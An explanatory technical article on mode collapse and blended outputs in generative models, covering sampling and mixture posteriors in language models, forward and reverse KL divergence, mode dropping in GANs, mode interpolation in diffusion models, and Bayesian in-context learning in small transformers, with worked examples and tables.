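# Mode collapse and blended behaviour in language models under ambiguous prompts

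## What a model can do when the prompt does not settle the behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on books, web pages, code and conversations, in which the same opening can lead in many directions. A question on a forum, for example, may get a polite answer, a rude one, a joke or a link. After training, the model can continue text in all of these ways. A *behaviour pattern* is any such recognisable way of continuing. It can be a task, an answer format, a viewpoint or a persona (a character whose traits and manner the text expresses). The prompt, the text that a user supplies, often does not determine the pattern. A prompt is *ambiguous* if it fits more than one pattern and *neutral* if it names no role, viewpoint or format.

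When a prompt does not settle the behaviour, a model may follow different patterns in different runs, or combine features of several patterns in a single output. It may also follow the same pattern in nearly every run, even though the training data or the question allows many. Researchers call this last outcome *mode collapse*, a term from work on adversarial image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture.

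Whether variety is welcome depends on the request. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on output variation, Dhingra (2026) notes that variation counts as an error when someone asks for the capital of France and as a merit when someone wants story ideas. Other questions have several right answers because they are loosely worded. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", where either Joe Biden or Donald Trump is correct, depending on the date.

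### Next-word probabilities and the mixture formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A separate procedure, the sampler, picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in real texts. A model with only this training is a *base model*. *Post-training*, which is further training on example conversations, human preferences or rewards, turns a base model into an assistant.

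The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, it draws each token with the probability the model gave it. If two candidate words have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, these become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. In the limit as T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the more likely word, which is called greedy decoding. Other common settings, such as top-k, top-p and min-p, cut off unlikely tokens. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) describes all these settings as modifying the "support or sharpness" of the next-token distribution. A narrow set of outputs can therefore result from the sampler's settings as well as from the model.

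For an ambiguous prompt it helps to write the distribution of whole outputs as a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and z is the behaviour pattern. The *posterior weight* of a pattern, p(z | x), is the probability that it is the right one given the prompt. p(y | x, z) is the probability of the output if that pattern were certainly the right one. The sum runs over all patterns. If 60% of the training texts that begin like the prompt continue formally and 40% casually, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and an output's total probability is 0.6 times its probability in formal text plus 0.4 times its probability in casual text.

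The weights change as text accumulates. By Bayes' rule, each new word multiplies a pattern's weight by the word's probability under that pattern, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula, with an integral in place of the sum, to explain how a model picks up a task from examples. In one example, a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then names Marie Curie. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues proved that the weights of rival patterns shrink exponentially as examples are added, provided the patterns are distinct enough to be distinguished by the examples. The proof assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, and the formula does not require a real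 network to contain a variable z. A prompt is ambiguous when its examples are too few, or too similar in probability under the competing patterns, for one weight to dominate.

The three outcomes can now have exact descriptions.

- In a *mixture across samples*, each output follows one pattern, and repeated runs follow different patterns in some proportion. A hundred runs with weights 0.6 and 0.4 would give about sixty formal answers and forty casual ones.
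- In a *blend within an output*, one output carries features of two or more patterns. Even a single run can reveal it, to a reader who knows the patterns.
- In *collapse*, a hundred runs give the same pattern a hundred times, or nearly so, whatever the proportions in the training data.

A single clean answer could come from either a mixture or a collapse, so experiments on either need repeated sampling. A blend, meaning one output with features of several patterns, can also be coherent, as when an answer sets out several viewpoints in turn. Dhingra calls this intra-response pluralism, distinguishes it from diversity across repeated responses, and reports that current models tend to trade variety between runs for pluralism within a single answer.

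### A two-word example

Suppose a prompt fits two patterns. Pattern A has weight 0.6 and always gives "Yes sir". Pattern B has weight 0.4 and always gives "Nah mate".

An exact sequential sampler draws "Yes" as the first word with probability 0.6 and "Nah" with probability 0.4. Pattern B cannot produce "Yes", so if the first word is "Yes", B's weight drops to zero and the second word must be "sir". Likewise, "Nah" can only be followed by "mate". The output is therefore "Yes sir" in 60% of runs and "Nah mate" in 40%, and never a hybrid such as "Yes mate".

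If the sampler instead draws each word independently, the first word is still "Yes" 60% of the time and the second is still "sir" 60% of the time, so each word on its own has the right frequency. But "Yes mate" appears with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and "Nah sir" with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so 48% of outputs are hybrids that match neither pattern.

Greedy decoding gives a third result. Every run yields "Yes sir", because "Yes" is the most likely first word and "sir" is the most likely word after it. The model still gives pattern B a probability of 40%, but it never appears in the output.

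Independent draws also occur in real systems. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) described a translation system that produced all its words at the same time. German has both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" for "Thank you", and such a system cannot allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". The same problem occurs in diffusion language models, which fill in many masked positions in parallel. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives "New City" as a hybrid of "New York" and "Mexico City", and *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) lists "Los Diego" among common errors in parallel decoding.

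Kang and colleagues also proved that better training cannot remove the error. Even an ideal model that draws several tokens at once must miss the true distribution by a fixed amount, called the total correlation. This is the sum of the entropies (a measure of uncertainty) of the separate tokens minus the entropy of the whole text. It is 0.97 bits for "Yes sir" and "Nah mate", while the error is zero when the model decodes one token at a time. They tested the theory by training LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion model, to replace one random item in a list with the letter F. When the model sampled every position of a long list in a single step, it succeeded in about 37% of cases, as the theory predicts. When it instead took the most likely token at every position, it always failed, because each item is more likely to stay the same than to change. Choosing the most likely token at each position independently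 can therefore produce an output that is wrong under every pattern.

Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest word each time, also doesn't always find the likeliest whole text. If pattern A divides its weight evenly between "Yes sir" and "Yes madam", greedy decoding still begins with "Yes", but the likeliest complete text is now "Nah mate", at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched LLaMA-7B, a base model, for its single likeliest response to each of 1,000 instructions. For 70.7% of them, that response was empty. An open question has so many good answers that each has a tiny probability, while there is only one empty answer. They argue that this would happen even in a perfectly trained model if a few empty responses were in its training data. A model's single likeliest text can therefore differ from the type of answer it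 gives most often. In research on mode collapse, a *mode* usually means a type of answer, a region of high probability that holds many similar texts.

### How a real model could still blend

The example is simple because the two patterns share no words. Suppose instead that both start with the same word, so that A gives "Well yes sir" and B gives "Well nah mate". "Well" is equally probable under both, so the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The next word determines the pattern, one step later than before, and exact sampling still produces no hybrids.

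Real patterns share more than an opening word. Suppose formal speakers follow "Well" with "yes" 90% of the time, and casual speakers do so 20% of the time. Formal speakers end with "sir" 95% of the time and "mate" 5% of the time, while casual speakers end with "mate" 95% of the time and "sir" 5% of the time. The weight of pattern A then changes as follows.

| Text so far | Weight of pattern A | Weight of pattern B |
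|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Well | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Well yes | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Well yes sir | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Well yes mate | 0.26 | 0.74 |

"Well yes mate" turns up in about 10% of outputs. An exact model produces it only as often as the training texts do, and most of those texts come from casual speakers who happened to agree. A reader might still class it as a blend, because it pairs the usual formal reply with the usual casual form of address. Shared words and divided weights do not by themselves create new hybrids, but they leave more than one continuation open for longer, and a faulty model can go wrong during that time.

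Imperfect learning is one such fault. In the two-word example, a model might only partly learn how the second word depends on the first. Suppose that, in a fraction ε of cases, it draws the second word from the overall frequencies, 60% "sir" and 40% "mate", regardless of the first word. Hybrids then make up 0.48ε of all outputs. A perfect model (ε = 0) produces none, a model with ε = 0.1 produces about one in twenty, and a model that has learned nothing about the connection (ε = 1) produces 48%.

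A simpler cause of blended output is training text that is itself blended. People do write "Yes mate", and they slip into one register while imitating another. A model that has learned such texts correctly will reproduce them. In that case the model has made no mistake, and the observer has failed to count "Yes mate" as a third pattern.

A network can also combine patterns by a rule other than the weighted sum. The clearest case is a network that must output a single number and trains on squared error, since its best prediction is an average of what the patterns prescribe. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) report a less obvious case in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*. They gave diffusion models "soft tokens", inputs that average the internal representations of several candidate words. They then compared the resulting predictions with the additive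 mixture, which is the weighted sum used above, and a multiplicative mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. All four models' predictions were closer to the multiplicative mixture. For LLaDA, the distance was 0.04 to the multiplicative mixture and 0.21 to the additive one.

Whether a model mixes patterns additively or multiplicatively affects how it answers an ambiguous prompt. Suppose two equally weighted patterns both open with "Well" 10% of the time. One opens with "Yes" 89% of the time and "Nah" 1%, and the other reverses those two figures. The additive mixture gives "Well" a probability of 10%. The multiplicative mixture gives it 35% and makes it the most likely word, because "Yes" and "Nah" each get only 1% from one of the patterns. Two patterns that each favour a definite answer could therefore combine to produce a noncommittal one. Kawamura and colleagues used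 artificial inputs that were absent from the models' training, so their result does not show that ordinary models treat ordinary prompts this way. It does show that whether a network follows the additive formula needs testing.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training fits one distribution to another, and the way it measures the misfit affects which errors survive. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

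KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and its value depends on their order. If P is the target and Q is the model, forward KL is KL(P ‖ Q). It becomes very large where the target has probability and the model has almost none, so a good fit must cover the whole target. Reverse KL, KL(Q ‖ P), becomes very large where the model places probability and the target has almost none, so a good fit must avoid those regions. Leaving out part of the target increases reverse KL comparatively little.

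*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference between forward and reverse KL by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising forward KL yields a wide curve that covers both peaks and the valley between them, while minimising reverse KL yields a curve that sits on one peak.

The same happens with words. Suppose the target is 60% "Yes sir" and 40% "Nah mate", but the model must draw its two words independently. The best fit by forward KL is the independent sampler described earlier, which blends the two replies into hybrids some of the time and has a divergence of 0.67 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives a hybrid any probability, so the only candidates are "Yes sir" every time, at 0.51 nats, and "Nah mate" every time, at 0.92. The best fit by reverse KL therefore collapses to "Yes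 sir".

Both results depend on the restriction. A model flexible enough to match the target brings both divergences to zero at the same point, so minimising either one does not force it to blend or collapse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links forward KL with training on example answers and reverse KL with training on rewards, which makes the contrast a popular explanation for the narrow output of assistants. It can only be a partial explanation, because rewards can also narrow the target itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that a model may therefore collapse by matching its target correctly.

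### Measuring spread and distance

Entropy, H = −Σ p · ln p, measures in nats how spread out a distribution is. A model that always gives the same output has an entropy of zero. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective support size*, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. It is ten for ten equally likely answers, but close to one if one of the ten has nearly all the probability.

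*Total variation distance* compares the model with a target, which neither of the previous quantities does. It is half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and the target's. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no output in common. The three ways of producing two words score as follows.

| Procedure | "Yes sir" | "Nah mate" | Hybrids | Entropy (nats) | Effective support size | Total variation distance from target |
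|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequential sampling | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Each word drawn independently | 36% | 16% | 48% | 1.35 | 3.84 | 0.48 |
| Likeliest word every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The procedure that produces hybrids has the highest entropy, so high diversity does not show that a model has kept its patterns separate. Low entropy does not show this either, because a model that always gave the hybrid answer "Yes mate" would have an entropy of zero.

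Two long free-text answers are almost never identical word for word, so someone must first decide which answers count as the same. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes several approaches in use, which compare the answers' vocabulary, the propositions they support, or their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). The choice affects the result. A hundred stories with the same plot but different wording are diverse when compared by vocabulary, but may be nearly uniform when compared by embeddings.

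Single words avoid much of this trouble. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) measured mode collapse on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. Across six models, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its words on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the thirty most frequent words in all three model families tested. Adjusting the models' weights raised the entropy of the vocabulary by 0.59 nats on average, equivalent to multiplying the effective support size by about 1.8.

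### Mode collapse and model collapse

Recent papers apply the term mode collapse mainly to post-trained models. *PRISM* (2026) defines it as a model's output distribution concentrating on a small set of familiar meanings, so that repeated samples keep taking the same approach. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models with publicly available weights. Common forms and subjects often led to repetitive poems, but with enough samples the same models also produced novel ones, without any special prompting. This suggests that the models can still produce the missing patterns, but with probabilities too low for them to show up in a few dozen samples.

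Mode collapse differs from *model collapse*, the degradation of models that train on the output of models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which a model produces text or images and a new model trains on them. Rare cases disappear a little more in each round, and variety shrinks. In a simple version, where the model is a bell curve trained only on its own samples, the width of the curve tends toward zero. Mode collapse can occur without this cycle, in a single model after one round of post-training or merely from a low temperature.

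The two terms still overlap in the literature. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse. One of them, sometimes called mode collapse, covers both collapse, in which modes present in the real data disappear, and blending, in which separate modes blur into one another.

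## Image generators that drop modes or draw between them

Generative adversarial networks, the best-known image generators of the late 2010s, tended to drop modes. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced them, sometimes produce images that fall between modes.

### Collapse in adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a way to train an image generator without calculating the probability of any image. It uses two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between two steps:

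1. The discriminator receives some real images and some generated ones. An update to its weights raises its output for the real images and lowers it for the generated ones.
2. The generator produces new images. An update to its weights changes them so that the discriminator's output for them rises.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

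where p_data(x) is the probability of image x in the real data and p_gen(x) is its probability under the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ideal game has its optimum where the two distributions are equal and D is ½ everywhere. A generator at that optimum has dropped nothing.

In practice, training alternates between small updates to the generator and the discriminator, and each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. Suppose the training images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator currently draws dogs 70% of the time. The best discriminator gives a dog a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.42 of being real, and a cat 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63. Against this discriminator, a generator that draws only cats scores higher than one that draws both. But once the generator draws only cats, the best discriminator's output falls to 0.33 for cats and rises to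 1 for dogs, so drawing only dogs now scores highest. The generator can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes a small experiment whose training data were eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. The generator cycled among the clusters and never covered more than one at a time.

The 2014 paper had already warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of z to the same image. This became known as mode collapse because the generator produces samples from only some of the modes in the data, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) wrote that complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. A generator might repeat the same colours and textures, or draw the same dog from several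 angles. He doubted that the choice of divergence caused the problem, because adversarial networks trained to approximate forward KL also dropped modes, even though forward KL heavily penalises missing ones. He suggested that the alternating updates were the cause.

Most countermeasures added information about variety to the training signal. One, called minibatch features, lets the discriminator compare each image with others in the same batch. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gave the discriminator several images to classify together, because a lack of variety is easier to spot in a set than in a single image. Metz and colleagues calculated how the discriminator would change over its next few updates and included that reaction in the generator's loss, a method called unrolling. They tested it on images of three handwritten digits. With a small discriminator, ordinary training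 covered an average of about 31 of the 1,000 possible combinations, and ten unrolled steps raised this to 327. Doubling the discriminator's size without unrolling raised it to 628, so much of the collapse in this test came from a weak discriminator.

This work is now mostly of historical interest because diffusion models have become the standard image generators, but they can lose variety too. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) found that a simple model trained on handwritten digits lost variety, and traced the loss to an architecture that did not suit the data.

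### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The step number t typically runs up to 1,000, and a_t falls from almost one to almost zero as t rises, so x_t is almost pure noise at the last steps. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image.

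Generation runs in the other direction, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the sampler removes a little of it. Many different images could have produced a very noisy one, and minimising squared error means predicting an average, so the early estimates of the clean image are blurred. The blur does no harm because the sampler takes only a small step before the network makes a new estimate. As the noise falls, the posterior weight of a single image should approach 1 and the blur should disappear.

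The predicted noise also gives the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the probability. The score points toward more probable images, and each denoising step moves the image in that direction.

### Samples between the peaks

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, tested whether denoising always ends at a real mode. They began by training a model on single numbers instead of images, using 50,000 numbers drawn with equal probability from three bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then drew 100 million samples from the trained model.

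Some samples fell in the gaps between neighbouring peaks, which contained no training data. Aithal and colleagues call this *mode interpolation*. They counted a sample as a hallucination if, for example, it lay more than six standard deviations from the nearest peak, which in these gaps means between 1.3 and 1.7 or between 2.3 and 2.7. The true distribution produces values that far out about twice in a billion draws, so 100 million draws should contain fewer than one on average.

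When they moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2, though they showed this only in histograms, without an exact count. In a grid of 25 two-dimensional peaks, the stray samples again lay between peaks that were nearest neighbours. More training data and more denoising steps both made stray samples rarer.

Aithal and colleagues attribute the interpolation to a score that changes too abruptly for the network to learn. With the peaks at 1 and 2, a value of 1.49 at the end of denoising has a 98% probability of belonging to the lower peak, and a value of 1.51 has the same probability of belonging to the upper one. Between these two values, the true score jumps from about −190, a strong push down, to about +190, a strong push up. The network learned a gentler slope, so it pushes values near the middle too weakly in either direction. When the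 researchers replaced the network's score with the true one, they saw no interpolation.

The choice of sampler also affects how often a model draws between modes. The DDPM sampler adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step, while DDIM, a common alternative, adds none. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) analysed both on mixtures of well-separated bell curves. They proved that a DDIM sample moves toward the line between the two nearest peaks and, if it arrives close enough to the midpoint, denoising ends before it reaches either peak. Fresh noise helps a DDPM sample move away from the midpoint. In their experiments with one trained network, DDIM produced more stray samples than DDPM regardless of the number of steps, and adding noise in a few steps near the end reduced the number of stray samples.

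Ashiq and colleagues prove their result for the exact score and present it as evidence that interpolation does not require a smoothed score. But the proof covers what happens to a sample near the midpoint, not how often samples get there. They also note that both samplers produce the same distribution under ideal conditions. With an exact score, stuck samples must therefore be extremely rare, which fits the earlier finding of no stuck samples. Interpolation probably results from the smoothed score and the lack of fresh noise acting together.

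### Extra squares and extra fingers

Aithal and colleagues next trained a model on 5,000 simple black-and-white images. Each image had three columns. The first could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of 0.5. No training image contained two copies of a shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. Averaging the pixels of two training images would have produced faint, overlapping shapes, so interpolation between pixels cannot explain an image with two whole squares.

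They looked instead at the network's internal representations, using t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional data as a flat map. On the map, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. They concluded that the network interpolates in its internal representation. The map is only weak evidence for this, because t-SNE can distort distances.

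A third model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight fingers. Aithal and colleagues compare the extra fingers to the extra squares, and hypothesize that mode interpolation causes the malformed hands that large image generators produce.

They also found a way to detect the faulty samples. In a normal sample, the estimate of the clean image settles down well before denoising ends, whereas in a faulty one it keeps changing. Their measure is the variance of the estimate over a chosen range of steps. Discarding samples with a high variance gave these results:

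| Experiment | Faulty samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three peaks on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 peaks | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The figures for hands come from only about 130 images, which the researchers labelled themselves. The method also works less well if the range of steps doesn't suit the dataset.

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, treat mode interpolation as a partial explanation. For each sample, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the image could vary. On 128 generated hands, this estimate separated faulty images from correct ones better than the variance did, even when they chose the range of steps that worked best for the variance. They think the model adds directions of variation that real hands lack, such as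 the number of fingers. This need not contradict Aithal and colleagues, since a path between two modes is also a direction of variation that the data lack.

Other follow-ups build on the original account. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to restore the sharp change in the score between modes, and *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses the variance measure in work on video. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation can be useful when a user wants a combination of attributes that never occur together in the training data.

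### Labels, prompts and guidance

The models above received no instructions about what to draw, which conditioning provides. In the simplest case, the network receives a class label c, such as "dog", with the noisy image and learns the distribution p(x | c) instead of p(x). If the three-peak model received a label identifying the peak, the distribution for each label would have a single peak, and the network would have no jump in the score to smooth over. Text prompts work similarly, except that another network first turns the words into numbers the denoising network can use. A prompt such as "a hand" still allows many poses, so it leaves many modes.

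Conditioning can also make collapse worse. *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE* (2018) considers adversarial networks conditioned on a detailed map of where each object should go. Each map is usually paired with only one real image, so the generator can collapse to that image and ignore other plausible ones. This problem is less likely with a label such as "dog", which covers many images.

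Most image generators strengthen the effect of a label or prompt with *classifier-free guidance*, a method by Ho and Salimans. During training, the program leaves out the label for a random share of the images, so the same network learns to predict noise with and without it. During generation, the sampler combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without label + w · (prediction with label − prediction without label)

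At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with the label. A larger w exaggerates the difference the label makes. Each image gets a probability roughly proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^w, so a larger w favours images that clearly fit the label.

Suppose 5% of all images are close-up portraits of dogs, all labelled "dog", and another 10% are park scenes, half of them labelled "dog". At w = 1, the label "dog" gives portraits and park scenes equally often. At w = 3, the weights are 0.05 and 0.10 × 0.5³ = 0.0125, so 80% of the images are portraits. At w = 5, the share is 94%. As w increases, the images match the label more reliably but vary less. Real samplers follow this formula only approximately.

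### What carries over to text

Base language models do not go through the adversarial cycle, because their training has no discriminator and heavily penalises missing patterns. Post-training with rewards is more like training a generator. If the reward or discriminator is fixed, a model scores highest on average by producing only the best-rated answer, unless another term in the loss prevents it.

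Averaging does not carry over directly to language models either. Goodfellow describes a network that predicted the next frame of a video of a turning head. It was trained on squared error, so it averaged the head's possible positions, which blurred the eyes and almost erased the ears. Pixels can be averaged because the grey halfway between black and white is also a valid value, but there is no word halfway between "sir" and "mate". This gap between words also made adversarial training hard to apply to text, since the generator must be able to adjust its output by tiny amounts.

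A blend in text must therefore combine whole words from different patterns, as "Yes mate" does. The pictures with two squares are a better parallel than the numbers between peaks, because each square is valid and only the combination is wrong. Smoothing could also explain the imperfect learning that produced hybrids in the two-word example. The casual pattern's weight should drop suddenly after "Yes", but a network might learn only a smooth approximation of that drop.

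## Small transformers trained on known mixtures of tasks

Nobody knows the exact proportions of behaviour patterns in a commercial language model's training data, so it is impossible to check directly whether the model gives each pattern the right posterior weight. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on artificial data whose proportions they set.

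Most of this work concerns *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The earlier prompt that paired Albert Einstein with "German" relies on this ability. If in-context learning is Bayesian inference, as Xie and colleagues proposed, each example should shift the posterior weights of the possible tasks by an amount researchers can calculate.

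The usual experiment, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces words with numbers. For each training sequence, a program draws a function f at random from a known distribution and writes out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The transformer predicts each output from everything before it. The function changes with each sequence, so the transformer must infer it from the examples. Since the researchers chose the distribution, they can often calculate the best possible prediction for a prompt and compare it with the transformer's.

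### Two lines that fit the same prompt

Suppose training contains two equally common tasks, y = 2x and y = −2x. If a prompt gives no examples and asks for y at x = 3, the answer is either 6 or −6.

If two tasks are equally likely and one gives 6 while the other gives −6, a model trained on squared error outputs 0, which neither task gives. Its squared error is then 36 for either task, whereas outputting 6 would give an error of 0 half the time and 144 the other half, an average of 72. A model that outputs a probability distribution should instead put half its probability on 6 and half on −6.

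Now suppose the outputs contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2, and the prompt includes the example x = 1, y = 2. Each task's weight is proportional to exp(−e² / 2σ²), where e is the task's error on the example. The first task predicts 2, so its error is 0, giving a value of 1. The second predicts −2, so its error is 4, giving exp(−16/8), or about 0.135. The first task's weight is therefore 1 / 1.135, about 0.88, and the best answer under squared error is the weighted average of 6 and −6, about 4.57.

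| Examples in the prompt | Weight of y = 2x | Squared-error answer at x = 3 | Distribution at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 50% around 6, 50% around −6 |
| One at x = 0, with any y | 0.50 | 0 | 50% around 6, 50% around −6 |
| One at x = 1, y = 2 | 0.88 | 4.57 | 88% around 6, 12% around −6 |
| Two at x = 1, y = 2 | 0.98 | 5.78 | 98% around 6, 2% around −6 |

An example at x = 0 has no effect because both tasks predict the same output there.

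Squared error forces the averaging that makes the answers 0 and 4.57 look like blends. A language model with the same posterior weights could instead answer near 6 in most runs and near −6 in the rest. Regression experiments therefore can't show whether a language model would blend its answers, but they can show whether a transformer has the right weights, because an answer of 4.57 is only possible here if the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

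### A transformer that matches the exact average

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal ran an early test of this kind in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (2023). They trained a 12-layer transformer on an equal mixture of two families of functions. Each function multiplied ten inputs by ten coefficients and added the results, with no noise. The first coefficient was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other. The other nine were drawn from a standard normal distribution in both families.

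The best prediction under squared error is the *posterior mean*, which is the average of the best answers for the two families, weighted by posterior probability, as in the two-line example. To see which function the transformer was using, Panwar and colleagues gave it 20 test inputs after the same examples and solved for the coefficients its answers implied.

With no examples, the implied first coefficient was about 0, halfway between 3 and −3. As examples were added, the exact posterior weight on the correct family rose from 0.5 toward 1, the weight on the other fell toward 0, and the implied coefficient moved to 3 or −3, depending on the correct family. The transformer's coefficients were almost identical to the exact ones at every prompt length. The error was zero after ten examples, which are enough to determine all ten coefficients.

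Two further tests make it unlikely that the match was a coincidence. In one, the first input was zero in every example, so the examples carried no information about the family. The implied coefficient stayed near 0 however many examples the prompt contained. In the other, a new transformer was trained on a mixture with two-thirds of the tasks from one family and one-third from the other. With no examples, its implied coefficient was about 1, matching the formula's value of 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1.

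Panwar and colleagues argue that these results are evidence against the common view that a model first recognises the task and then solves it. If the transformer had picked one family at the start, its implied coefficient would have been 3 or −3, even with no examples.

They also trained transformers on mixtures that included decision trees and small neural networks. Given enough examples in the prompt, each transformer performed nearly as well as a model trained only on that prompt's task family. This is weaker evidence, because a low final error doesn't show how the transformer weighted the families earlier in the prompt.

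Panwar and colleagues also tested what a transformer does by default when the prompt leaves the answer mostly open. They trained it on sums of waves from ten families. The first family contained only the lowest frequency, the second contained the lowest two, and so on. Given two examples, the transformer mostly guessed low-frequency functions. This could have reflected either a built-in preference for simple answers or the training mixture, in which the lowest frequency appeared in all ten families and the highest in only one. When the researchers trained on a mixture weighted toward high frequencies, the transformer favoured high ones, so the default came from the training proportions.

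These experiments show that ordinary training can give a transformer nearly exact posterior weights, but not that large language models have them. Panwar and colleagues point out that the order of the examples made no difference to their transformers, as expected of exact inference on such data, but strongly affects the output of large language models.

### Measured errors with two and three families

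*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a model's expected squared error into two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the model's answer and the exact posterior mean. The *posterior variance* is the error that even the exact posterior mean has, because the prompt leaves the function uncertain. In the two-line example, the exact posterior mean of 4.57 still has an expected squared error of about 15, excluding noise in the new output. More training can shrink only the Bayes gap, while more examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance.

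The first test had two families with five inputs each. One was linear, and the other applied tanh, a curve that flattens at both ends, to each input before multiplying it by a coefficient. The coefficients averaged 3 in the linear family and −3 in the other, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. After training on 12.8 million prompts, a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture had a Bayes gap below 0.01. After about three or four examples, its error was nearly as low as that of an exact predictor that knew the family in advance. Three or four may not be typical, because coefficients of opposite sign make two families easy to tell apart.

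A harder test added a third family and varied the noise. The table compares the transformer with two exact predictors, one that infers the family from the examples and one that is given the family.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Examples | Weight on wrong families | Transformer's error | Exact, family unknown | Exact, family known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
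| 0.1 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 8.0% | 3.14 | 2.88 | 2.11 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.25% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9.3% | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.54% | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

After a single example at the lowest noise, the error was 19.2 for the transformer, 18.0 for the exact predictor that wasn't given the family, and 4.1 for the exact predictor that was. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the family. More noise left more weight on the wrong families. After five examples, that weight was about five times as high at a noise of 0.5 as at 0.1.

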